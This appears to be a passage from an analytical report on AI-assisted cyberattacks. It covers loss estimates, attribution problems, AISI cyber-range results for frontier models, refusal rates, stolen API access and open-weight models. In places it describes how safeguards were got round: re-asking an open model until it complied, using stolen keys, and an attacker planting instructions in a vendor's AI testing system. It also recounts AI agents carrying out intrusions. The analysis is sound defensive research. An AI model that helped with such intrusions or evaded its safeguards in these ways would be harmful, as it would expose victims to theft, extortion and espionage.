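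Schneier's argument fails for equipment that nobody supports. If the maker of Orrin's gateway has gone out of business or stopped issuing updates for that model, defenders can find the flaw, but Orrin will have no patch to install. Each new discovery helps only attackers until Orrin replaces the device. Network edge appliances are attractive targets even when they are supported. They had 14% of the vulnerabilities that Google saw attackers exploit in the first eight months of 2026, and the Hunan group was studying these appliances too.

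Schneier is probably right about browsers, cloud services and phones, whose makers can search their own code and send fixes to all their users within days. He may be right about curl if its maintainers get reports they can trust. A small company with a ten-year-old gateway will benefit little until the company replaces it.

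## Serious harm: what AI-assisted intrusions have cost

As of early December 2026, no public evidence appears to connect an AI-assisted intrusion with a death, a hospital shutdown or a loss near $1 billion. But attackers who used AI have stolen the records of very large numbers of people, extorted companies and copied military technology. Nobody has a reliable total for the cost. AI's share is even less certain, because the main statistics either leave out much of the harm or don't record whether the attacker used AI.

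### Five kinds of harm

An intrusion at Orrin Marine, the invented manufacturer, could do five kinds of harm. Orrin loses money if it pays a ransom, hires investigators or rebuilds its servers. Its 600 employees suffer if criminals get their bank details from the payroll. The theft of secret drawings may hurt the navy that buys Orrin's equipment more than it hurts Orrin. Customers lose a service if the intruder shuts down the factory. Somebody could be injured if the intruder tampers with the equipment and a ship runs aground.

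Crime statistics measure financial losses best, because victims can report a sum. For stolen private records, they usually give only the number taken, which is a poor guide to harm. A million stolen email addresses may do less harm than a searchable list of 5,000 people and their political opinions, like the one the hacktivist GTG-50029 could offer.

Espionage barely appears in loss figures. The owner of a stolen secret still has the original and may never learn that someone copied it. Any harm comes later, when a foreign weapons designer or negotiator uses the information. That harm produces no invoice, and a ministry is unlikely to file an insurance claim for it. The GTG-1002 campaign of September 2025 could therefore have badly damaged several governments without adding to the year's recorded losses.

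Breach counts include some spying. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found an espionage motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, but only 2% in healthcare. These percentages include only discovered spying and do not measure its cost.

The Russian group GTG-20006's intrusions are a good example of harm that cost estimates can miss. According to Anthropic, the group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and recovered the list of hardware parts, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The company whose kit was stolen might pay no more than a few weeks of investigators' fees. The harm would be serious if Russia used the information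 to defeat or copy the drones, but there is no public evidence about whether it has.

### The ShinyHunters thefts

The best-documented damage to private records comes from GTG-50014, Anthropic's name for a group of suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay.

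Anthropic says the affiliates "accessed" an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, which doesn't establish how many records they copied. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If that's true, it is the closest any of these thefts came to physical harm, but Anthropic doesn't report that they used the ability.

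Some affiliates attacked companies that run software online for other businesses. If Orrin's payroll software runs on a supplier's servers, a thief who breaks into the supplier may get Orrin's payroll without touching Orrin's network. After one such break-in, the affiliates took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attack on a software supplier reached the data of thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped that attacker understand the supplier's systems, create privileged login tokens and build tools to export data in bulk.

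These supplier attacks matter for the question of catastrophe because they combine many small losses in a single incident. If 2,000 organisations lost data in one break-in, and each lost $500,000 on average, the total would be $1 billion. Anthropic doesn't name the ShinyHunters victims or give any of their losses in dollars, so outsiders cannot check whether the real average was anywhere near $500,000.

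An average from other breaches is a poor substitute for the missing loss figures. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM studied 602 organisations and put the average cost of a breach at about $6 million. Multiplying this by 200 customers gives $1.2 billion, which would seem to put the first supplier attack over California's threshold. But IBM's average is for organisations that suffered breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records. Many of the 200 customers may have lost much less than that, and the thieves never entered their networks, so these did not have to be rebuilt. The average is just as misleading for the airline, whose systems held far more records than were exposed in any breach IBM studied.

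Other AI-assisted attackers have done similar damage on a smaller scale. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Satter (2026) reports in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* that hackers used a coding assistant to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. The breach of nine Mexican government agencies may still be the largest reported theft by number of people affected.

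### How much of the harm AI caused

AI assistance seldom accounts for the whole cost of an AI-assisted intrusion. Suppose a theft would cost Orrin $5 million, and the intruder has a 40% chance of succeeding without AI and a 50% chance with it. Using AI raises Orrin's expected loss from $2 million to $2.5 million, so $500,000 of the expected loss is due to AI. A news report of the theft would give the full $5 million as the cost of an AI-assisted attack.

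Not all the harm in the ShinyHunters cases should be attributed to AI. Anthropic notes that the collective was already known for several large data thefts followed by demands for payment, so its affiliates would probably have robbed some of the same companies without AI, perhaps more slowly. An agent that can work out an unfamiliar supplier's systems in an afternoon probably helped them reach more of the suppliers' customers, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't show how many more.

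In the attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026, AI may have made more difference, but the known harm was smaller. Shim and Goh (2026) report in *So. Korean Banks Were Likely Hacked by China-Based Actor With AI Agent* that the security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign to a 26-year-old, probably in Guangdong province, who used Claude Code and a Chinese open-source testing tool. At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local media, and one person would have struggled to attack that many by hand in a few weeks. Shinhan Bank said the personal information of about 25,000 customers was compromised, while KB Kookmin Bank said 119 customers' information had leaked. Judging the campaign by its number of targets would therefore greatly overestimate the damage at a bank like KB Kookmin.

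AI may also only shift some of the harm from one victim to another. If AI leads a gang to rob Orrin instead of another manufacturer, Orrin's loss is real but the total harm has not changed. The total rises when attackers rob more victims, choose more valuable ones or do more damage to each.

### Deaths, outages and losses near $1 billion

A cyberattack is most likely to kill someone at a hospital, and attacks have shut hospitals down. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident forced the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). No investigator appears to have publicly linked that incident to AI. Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* describes the hackers who attack healthcare as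 "increasingly enabled by artificial intelligence". That may well be true of these hackers as a group, but it isn't evidence that AI contributed to a particular outage.

The AI-assisted attacks on record were mostly thefts, which leave the victim's services running. GTG-2002, the 2025 extortionist whose targets included healthcare providers and emergency services, did not encrypt their machines. The attacker who tried to get from a Mexican water utility's office network into its control system failed. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and found that only 2.8% of the recorded activity belonged to the "impact" category, which covers destroying data and disrupting systems. But criminals who want to disrupt a hospital may be using other companies' models, or using ransomware they already have for the disruption itself.

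Two large sums sometimes appear in discussions of AI-enabled crime, but neither is the cost of an AI-assisted intrusion. The first is the $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea stole in 2025. In the CSIS analysis, Jiwon Lim attributes it to operations that used AI throughout, chiefly schemes in which North Koreans get remote jobs under false identities. But about $1.5 billion of that came from a single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and no public evidence shows that the thieves needed AI. That theft is more useful as a benchmark, because it shows that hackers could steal more than $1 billion in one incident by conventional means.

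The second is the $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025. The total is close to California's threshold, but it combines 22,364 separate complaints. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), $632 million of it came from investment scams, in which criminals used AI to generate conversations and fake celebrity videos. Crimes the FBI classes as cyber threats, including data breaches, malware and ransomware, made up about $6.3 million, or 0.7%.

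The lack of a known AI-assisted disaster is fairly good evidence that no AI-assisted attack has done damage on the scale of NotPetya, since a $10 billion loss would attract investigators from many companies and governments. It is weaker evidence that no such attack has caused a single death or a week-long outage, because a hospital that is attacked usually doesn't know whether the attacker used AI, and the AI developer usually doesn't know what harm followed.

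### What past attacks imply

In Transformer, John Halstead uses the cost of NotPetya and other past attacks to make a base-rate argument, a prediction of how often something will happen based on how often it has happened before. In decades of attacks, some by states, no hacker has caused a loss of $100 billion.

The argument is good evidence about ordinary attacks, because there have been so many of them, but weaker evidence about the rarest. Suppose cyberattacks have been capable of causing over $100 billion in damage for 25 years. If the true chance of such an attack were 11% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. So the absence of such an attack, taken alone, cannot rule out a yearly risk of several percent. The sizes of smaller attacks make a risk that high unlikely, since only one attack is thought to have reached even $10 billion. But NotPetya cost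 perhaps 20 or 50 times as much as what Halstead considered a typical very large attack, and when losses vary this much, the largest so far may be a poor guide to how large they could get.

Carissa Véliz objects that nobody has used language models this way before, so the past may not apply. On its own, this objection would count against any forecast about a new technology. It becomes stronger if we can identify what used to keep losses low and whether AI changes it.

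AI could raise losses a lot if they stayed low because few people had the skill to attack important systems, but it will make less difference if skilled attackers didn't want to cause a disaster. States that could release something like NotPetya have reasons to hold back, including the risk of retaliation and of damage to their own companies. Criminals want victims who can still pay. Both explanations are probably partly right, so the main worry is that AI might give a state's abilities to someone without its reasons for restraint. The attackers described so far mostly wanted money, secrets or publicity. The base rate therefore supports Halstead's judgment about the models of 2025 fairly well, but it becomes less reliable as the skill needed for an attack falls.

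### Why the aggregate figures don't isolate AI

If AI has a large effect on crime, it should eventually appear in national and industry totals. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024 (CyberScoop, *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, 2026). About 85% of this was fraud, and nobody knows how many victims never report their losses. The FBI has no AI-related category for 2023 or 2024, so it can't show whether AI-related losses have grown.

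The FBI's figure for AI-related intrusions is probably much too low. Somebody who lost their savings after watching a fake video of a celebrity may realise that AI was involved, but a company that finds a new administrator account on its server can't tell from that whether the intruder used AI. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, with a combined loss of $0. That total is also low because the FBI's ransomware losses normally exclude lost business, staff time, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims report no sum at all.

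Because of these exclusions, the FBI's total is far below what ransomware costs. The FBI recorded $32 million in losses from 3,611 complaints about ransomware of every kind, or about $9,000 each. Sophos (2026), a security company, put the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million. At that average, 3,611 attacks would have cost about $6 billion. This is only a rough figure, because Sophos's average comes from a different group of victims.

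Median ransom payments have fallen, but this is compatible with AI making extortion more profitable. If AI made small companies worth attacking, many small payments would lower the median while raising criminals' total income. Verizon found that the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875 and that 69% of victims did not pay. Sophos also found a fall, but to $769,000, more than five times Verizon's median. Sophos counts organisations with 100 to 250 employees as small, whereas many of the companies that criminals attack are much smaller. The choice of sample evidently makes more difference to the median than the change from one year to the next.

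Verizon's data cover October 2024 to November 2025, a period that includes the two central campaigns but none of the 2026 attacks. Ransomware featured in 48% of breaches, up from 44%. Attackers most often got in through software vulnerabilities (31% of breaches), ahead of stolen credentials (13%). AI could have contributed, but worse patching alone could also produce more break-ins of this kind. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days to do it.

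Verizon's section on attackers' use of AI reports that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware activity involved techniques with at most one known malware example. This fits the view that AI mostly helped people do familiar things. But Guru and colleagues write that they supplied some of their results for Verizon's report. The two sources may agree partly because they share data from Anthropic's banned accounts, so we shouldn't count them as independent.

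CrowdStrike (2026) announced an 89% rise in attacks by AI-using adversaries. That rise could come entirely from existing attackers adopting AI, with no increase in total attacks or harm. Suppose 100 gangs each carry out ten attacks a year. If ten of them use AI in the first year and 19 in the second, attacks by AI-using gangs rise 90%, from 100 to 190, while the total stays at 1,000. CrowdStrike's count also doesn't measure the harm the attacks caused.

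Insurers have better data on losses because customers report them to make claims. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) reports that the overall frequency of claims at the insurer Coalition was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. If AI had made intrusions far more common by then, Coalition's customers were largely unaffected. The exception was email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a company's inbox, often to redirect a payment. These claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI contributed, which is plausible because AI can now write the phishing message, steal the login and search the inbox for invoices. But Coalition's figures cannot separate AI's effect from other causes, such as criminals selling one another better phishing kits.

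Cyber incidents appeared to be increasing more broadly by autumn 2026. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of the incidents to AI.

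A difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the incidents were independent, but one flaw in a widely used product or one break-in at a software supplier can cause dozens of reports in the same fortnight. Two fortnights are also too few to show a trend, and Marsh counts a blocked attack the same as a ruinous one. Schnur mentions victims' slower containment of attacks as another cause. The increase is a good reason not to apply Coalition's reassuring figures for 2025 to the end of 2026, though it doesn't show how much AI has added.

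### A worked example of expected losses

When totals can't isolate AI's effect, we can instead build an estimate from its parts. The expected loss from an attacker is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the average loss per success. The following example uses invented numbers for one criminal operator in one year.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30 | 300 |
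| Chance of success | 10% | 5% |
| Successful intrusions | 3 | 15 |
| Average loss | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss | $6 million | $30 million |

The operator with AI is sloppier and fails 19 times out of 20, but makes so many attempts that the harm is five times as large, an increase of $24 million a year. About 42 such operators would add $1 billion a year, although a typical incident would cost only $2 million, or one five-hundredth of California's $1 billion threshold.

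The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If the chance of success with AI were 1% instead of 5%, the operator would manage three intrusions, as many as before, and AI would add nothing to total losses. The same would be true if the extra victims were small enough to bring the average loss down to $400,000. Also, 42 operators would make 12,600 attempts a year between them, so they would sometimes break into the same companies or find that an earlier victim had improved its defences.

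*How One Hacker Used AI Agents, a Few Thousand Dollars* (Satter, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies while a researcher watched. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), which appears to cover the same case, reports attacks on more than 1,200 websites and a cost of roughly $50 for some of the successful break-ins. If each company had one website, around 8% of the attacks succeeded, so a 5% success rate is plausible for easy targets.

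The assumed loss of $2 million is harder to defend. It is close to Sophos's $1.7 million average for recovering from ransomware, but a $50 break-in to a company's website may expose only a customer list. Real operators who attack hundreds of victims cheaply probably cause a lower average loss than the example assumes, and they may also make thousands of attempts instead of 300.

The example also leaves out rare disasters, the only losses that could count as catastrophic. Suppose each operator has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $5 billion loss, for instance by disabling a supplier that thousands of companies depend on. This adds $5 million to the expected loss from each operator, much less than the $24 million from ordinary break-ins. Yet with 42 independent operators, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 4% a year. An estimate based on average losses can therefore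 be roughly right about the cost of AI-assisted crime and still miss the catastrophic risk that OpenAI and California define.

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, published a more elaborate set of models in December 2025. Its nine models divide different types of attack into steps taken from ATT&CK and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated these quantities from AI models' scores on hacking tests. The calculation carries the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final result. Dividing attacks into steps has an advantage over giving a single figure, because a critic who thinks the total is wrong can see which step to dispute. The inputs are still largely judgments about what a test score means for crime, and an AI model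 that does well on a test without defenders may do worse against a company with defenders.

The risk scores that Guru and colleagues gave to banned accounts can't replace those judgments, because the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002 got the maximum score although most of its attempts failed. Better estimates would require insurers and investigators to record any evidence of AI use and the victim's losses for both failed and successful attacks.

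## How long a verdict on "current models" holds

Loss figures lag behind model releases. Verizon's 2026 report covers breaches up to November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who cites such figures to show that "current models are not dangerous" needs to specify the model, its safeguards, and the date when the claim was true.

The date of a verdict matters even if the model stays the same. GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025, had to build its own framework, but within a year anyone could download one, such as PentAGI. The September 2025 version of Claude was no more capable by then, but many more people could have used it to attack thirty organisations.

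### Two test networks, eight months apart

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its skill with software flaws, was the first model to finish AISI's cyber range. The range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

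AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive research and keeps its office, administration and research systems separate. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and security software monitors each machine. AISI did not deliberately add a way in. The model starts without passwords on a machine connected to the network, and has to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

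| Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None of 10 (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The smallest demand Anthropic reported from the 2025 extortionist was $75,000, enough for more than 400 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

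The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, most of which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not expect the same help. Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI read the alerts or tried to remove the intruder. A company with a night shift would have had many chances to do so in 15 hours. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked poorly in the simulation. The machines' patches dated from before September 2026.

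The models also started from a better position than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that face the internet. This removed a stage of a real intrusion, though real intruders often get past that stage with a stolen password. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the mistake has little effect on the comparison between models, but it weakens the evidence that the Astra models can break into a hardened company from the outside.

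All twelve runs succeeded, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if the true success rate were below about 78%. But they all attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so the results are weak evidence about other networks. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A real company's network would take longer to search, but intruders hope to find forgotten old machines there.

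Even a single model name can refer to more than one version. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes AISI's test of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that the earlier one had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview did not stay ahead of other models for long. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones.

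AISI also underestimated how fast models' hacking abilities would improve. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, tasks would become nearly three times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier projections.

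### The "High" and "Critical" ratings

The cyber ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework closely match the tiers in its newer governance framework. "High" corresponds to the middle tier, for models that can automate whole attacks or the search for useful vulnerabilities. "Critical" corresponds to the top tier, for models that can either build zero-day exploits unaided for many hardened critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

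OpenAI went from first treating a model as High for cybersecurity to first rating one Critical in about seven months. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it released the model in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still unreleased. By 2 September it had decided that Astra met that threshold, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at its launch in November.

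Outside tests in September also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated "Elite", the top category. Someone who read only the Elite result could reasonably have concluded that the most difficult targets were still safe from AI.

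AISI considers its December results consistent with the Critical rating. They best fit the second half of the definition, because the models received an objective but no instructions. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The results are weaker evidence for the first half, which concerns many real critical systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulation. But a model needs to meet only one half to count as Critical.

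### What a failed test can miss

The espionage campaign of September 2025 led some readers to object that Anthropic had underestimated its own models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, about two weeks after it first noticed the campaign. The system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported that Sonnet 4.5 had failed the most difficult hacking challenges and that feedback from expert testers suggested it was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". In November Anthropic revealed that the spies had got Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work. They must have used an older model, presumably no better at hacking, because Sonnet 4.5 was not yet out.

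The system card is defensible if read narrowly. People approved each major stage of the campaign, the tools were ordinary and most attempts failed, so the operation was neither autonomous in its decisions nor technically advanced. But in November Anthropic described the campaign as "largely executed without human intervention". Both descriptions can be right only if the card was about who makes the decisions and the November report was about who carries out the steps. A customer or official reading the card in October could not have known this.

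The objectors also pointed out that a model can be useful to a criminal without solving the hardest challenges, because many organisations are easy to break into. A test for advanced operations can correctly find none and still miss the abilities that attackers are using that month.

Failed tests are also harder to interpret than successful ones. A model that breaks into a test network can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given a poor framework or too little computing time. AISI found that models kept making progress on The Last Ones as they were given more computing, up to the limit it had set, and it acknowledges that a better framework or a human guide could improve the results on Zero Energy. Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy every time, was one of the two models OpenAI was testing in July when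 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company.

### Why nobody has caught attackers using the strongest Claude models

Because of safeguards, what an attacker can get a model to do may differ from what the model can do in a test. In its hacking cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models. All of the attackers had used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse of the stronger models that Anthropic reported was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers.

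Anthropic credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing its ability to do harmful cyber tasks, but other factors may explain the finding just as well. Only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview even after Anthropic expanded the programme. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April that even CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, did not have it. With so few users, one would expect little misuse even if the model refused nothing. Mythos 5 dates only from June 2026, so attackers had less than three months to misuse it before the period ended. Attackers may also have been content with Opus, which was good enough to steal data from hundreds of companies. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects, and detection took up to two weeks in the case of GTG-1002.

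The finding is therefore better evidence about restricted access than about refusals. OpenAI has measured refusals more directly, in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made eight attempts would still have about an even chance of getting through at least once.

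Real attempts are not independent, and someone who keeps trying is easier to notice. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and its safety overview describes testing GPT-6 Astra against tricks that had worked on earlier models. These measures depend on the developer knowing who is using its model, which makes stolen access a serious problem.

For roughly three weeks, affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters used one victim's key to an AI service to attack other organisations. A stolen key might also give the thief its owner's privileges, such as a security company's permission to use a model for risky testing, at least until someone notices the theft.

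Anthropic's clearest case of an attacker going after a restricted model is GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortionist who had earlier attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The criminal planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing system and so obtained the vendor's keys for several AI providers, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes to it, but all failed.

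The criminal never got into Anthropic's own systems, which is reassuring, but this was one financially motivated attacker over a short period. A state's intelligence service could keep trying for longer, or recruit an employee at one of the organisations with access. The case also shows that some criminals want the strongest models enough to make an effort to get them, which makes it less likely that Opus was good enough for everyone.

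Criminals can also buy access from resellers who get keys from thieves and rotate them until they run out. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap "Claude" access that connected customers to another developer's model, while its software stole their real Claude logins. A reseller's receipt for Claude access on a hacker's computer therefore does not prove that Claude carried out the attack.

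### Open models and copied frameworks

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so an attacker does not need to steal access. The developer cannot take the model back, and users can often train away its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

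Open-weight models have been less capable than the best closed ones, so defenders have had some time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

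That July, Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looked much less threatening than the leading American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete exploit. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

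Less than five months later, that verdict no longer held for the model's successor. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. If the delay of four to seven months also applies to Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026, an equally capable open model would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match later jumps in ability, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a model released after the large jumps of spring 2026.

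Frameworks spread faster than models because copying one costs almost nothing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that people were attacking organisations in several sectors with frameworks originally designed for authorised testing. It named Artex as the one attracting the most attention, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Refusals by the strongest closed models and restrictions on who may use them can do little to stop attackers who use open models.

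But the NCSC also found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. So freely available frameworks and open models had by then made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is serious for an organisation that neglects patching. They had not yet given ordinary criminals the abilities AISI found in Astra.

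### What a dated verdict is good for

People who judged the models of 2025 not catastrophically dangerous can reply that their judgment still stands, because they were talking about the models of the time and nothing OpenAI releases in 2026 can make a statement about 2025 false. This is a good answer to anyone who cites Astra to show that John Halstead was wrong about the models he knew. Halstead, a researcher, doubted in 2025 that AI could break into critical infrastructure by itself. AISI's tests give his view some support. None of the 2025 models in its comparison on The Last Ones, which included Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, finished a simulated attack on a weakly defended network.

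Even with this reply, later discoveries about the same models could show that the judgment was wrong. If Sonnet 4.5 finished The Last Ones using a framework from 2026, that would show the model had more potential in 2025 than its testers realised. The reply also covers only the original claim. A person who repeats "current models are not dangerous" in December 2026 is making a new claim about different models, and Halstead's evidence from 2025 cannot support it.

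The NCSC's statements in autumn 2026 show how quickly a correct claim can go out of date. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The September statement was probably correct when it was made, since attacks take time to discover and report, but a company that relied on it to postpone security work until the new year would have made a mistake.

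How much this matters depends on how long a decision lasts. Suppose Orrin Marine, the invented manufacturer, needs 18 months to budget for a new network gateway, choose one and install it. Knowing that today's models cannot break into its present gateway does little to help Orrin, because attackers will have newer models long before the replacement arrives. A developer that keeps control of its model can rely on a shorter-lived verdict, because it can test the model again when a better framework appears and tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if the result is bad. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it cannot tighten the safeguards on other people's copies or withdraw them, so it has to judge what people will be able to do with the model for as long as copies exist.

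Assuming that every new model is dangerous would also be a mistake. Kimi K3 scored far below the American models in July, and treating it like Mythos Preview would have deprived defenders of a cheap tool they could run privately.

A developer can partly avoid both mistakes by acting on a margin of safety instead of waiting for a firm verdict. In August 2026, OpenAI scaled up testing of Astra's safeguards and security because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. About a month later, it concluded that Astra had. This method works only if the tests are hard enough to give a warning. AISI's hardest range gave very little warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and the next models tested solved it in every completed run.
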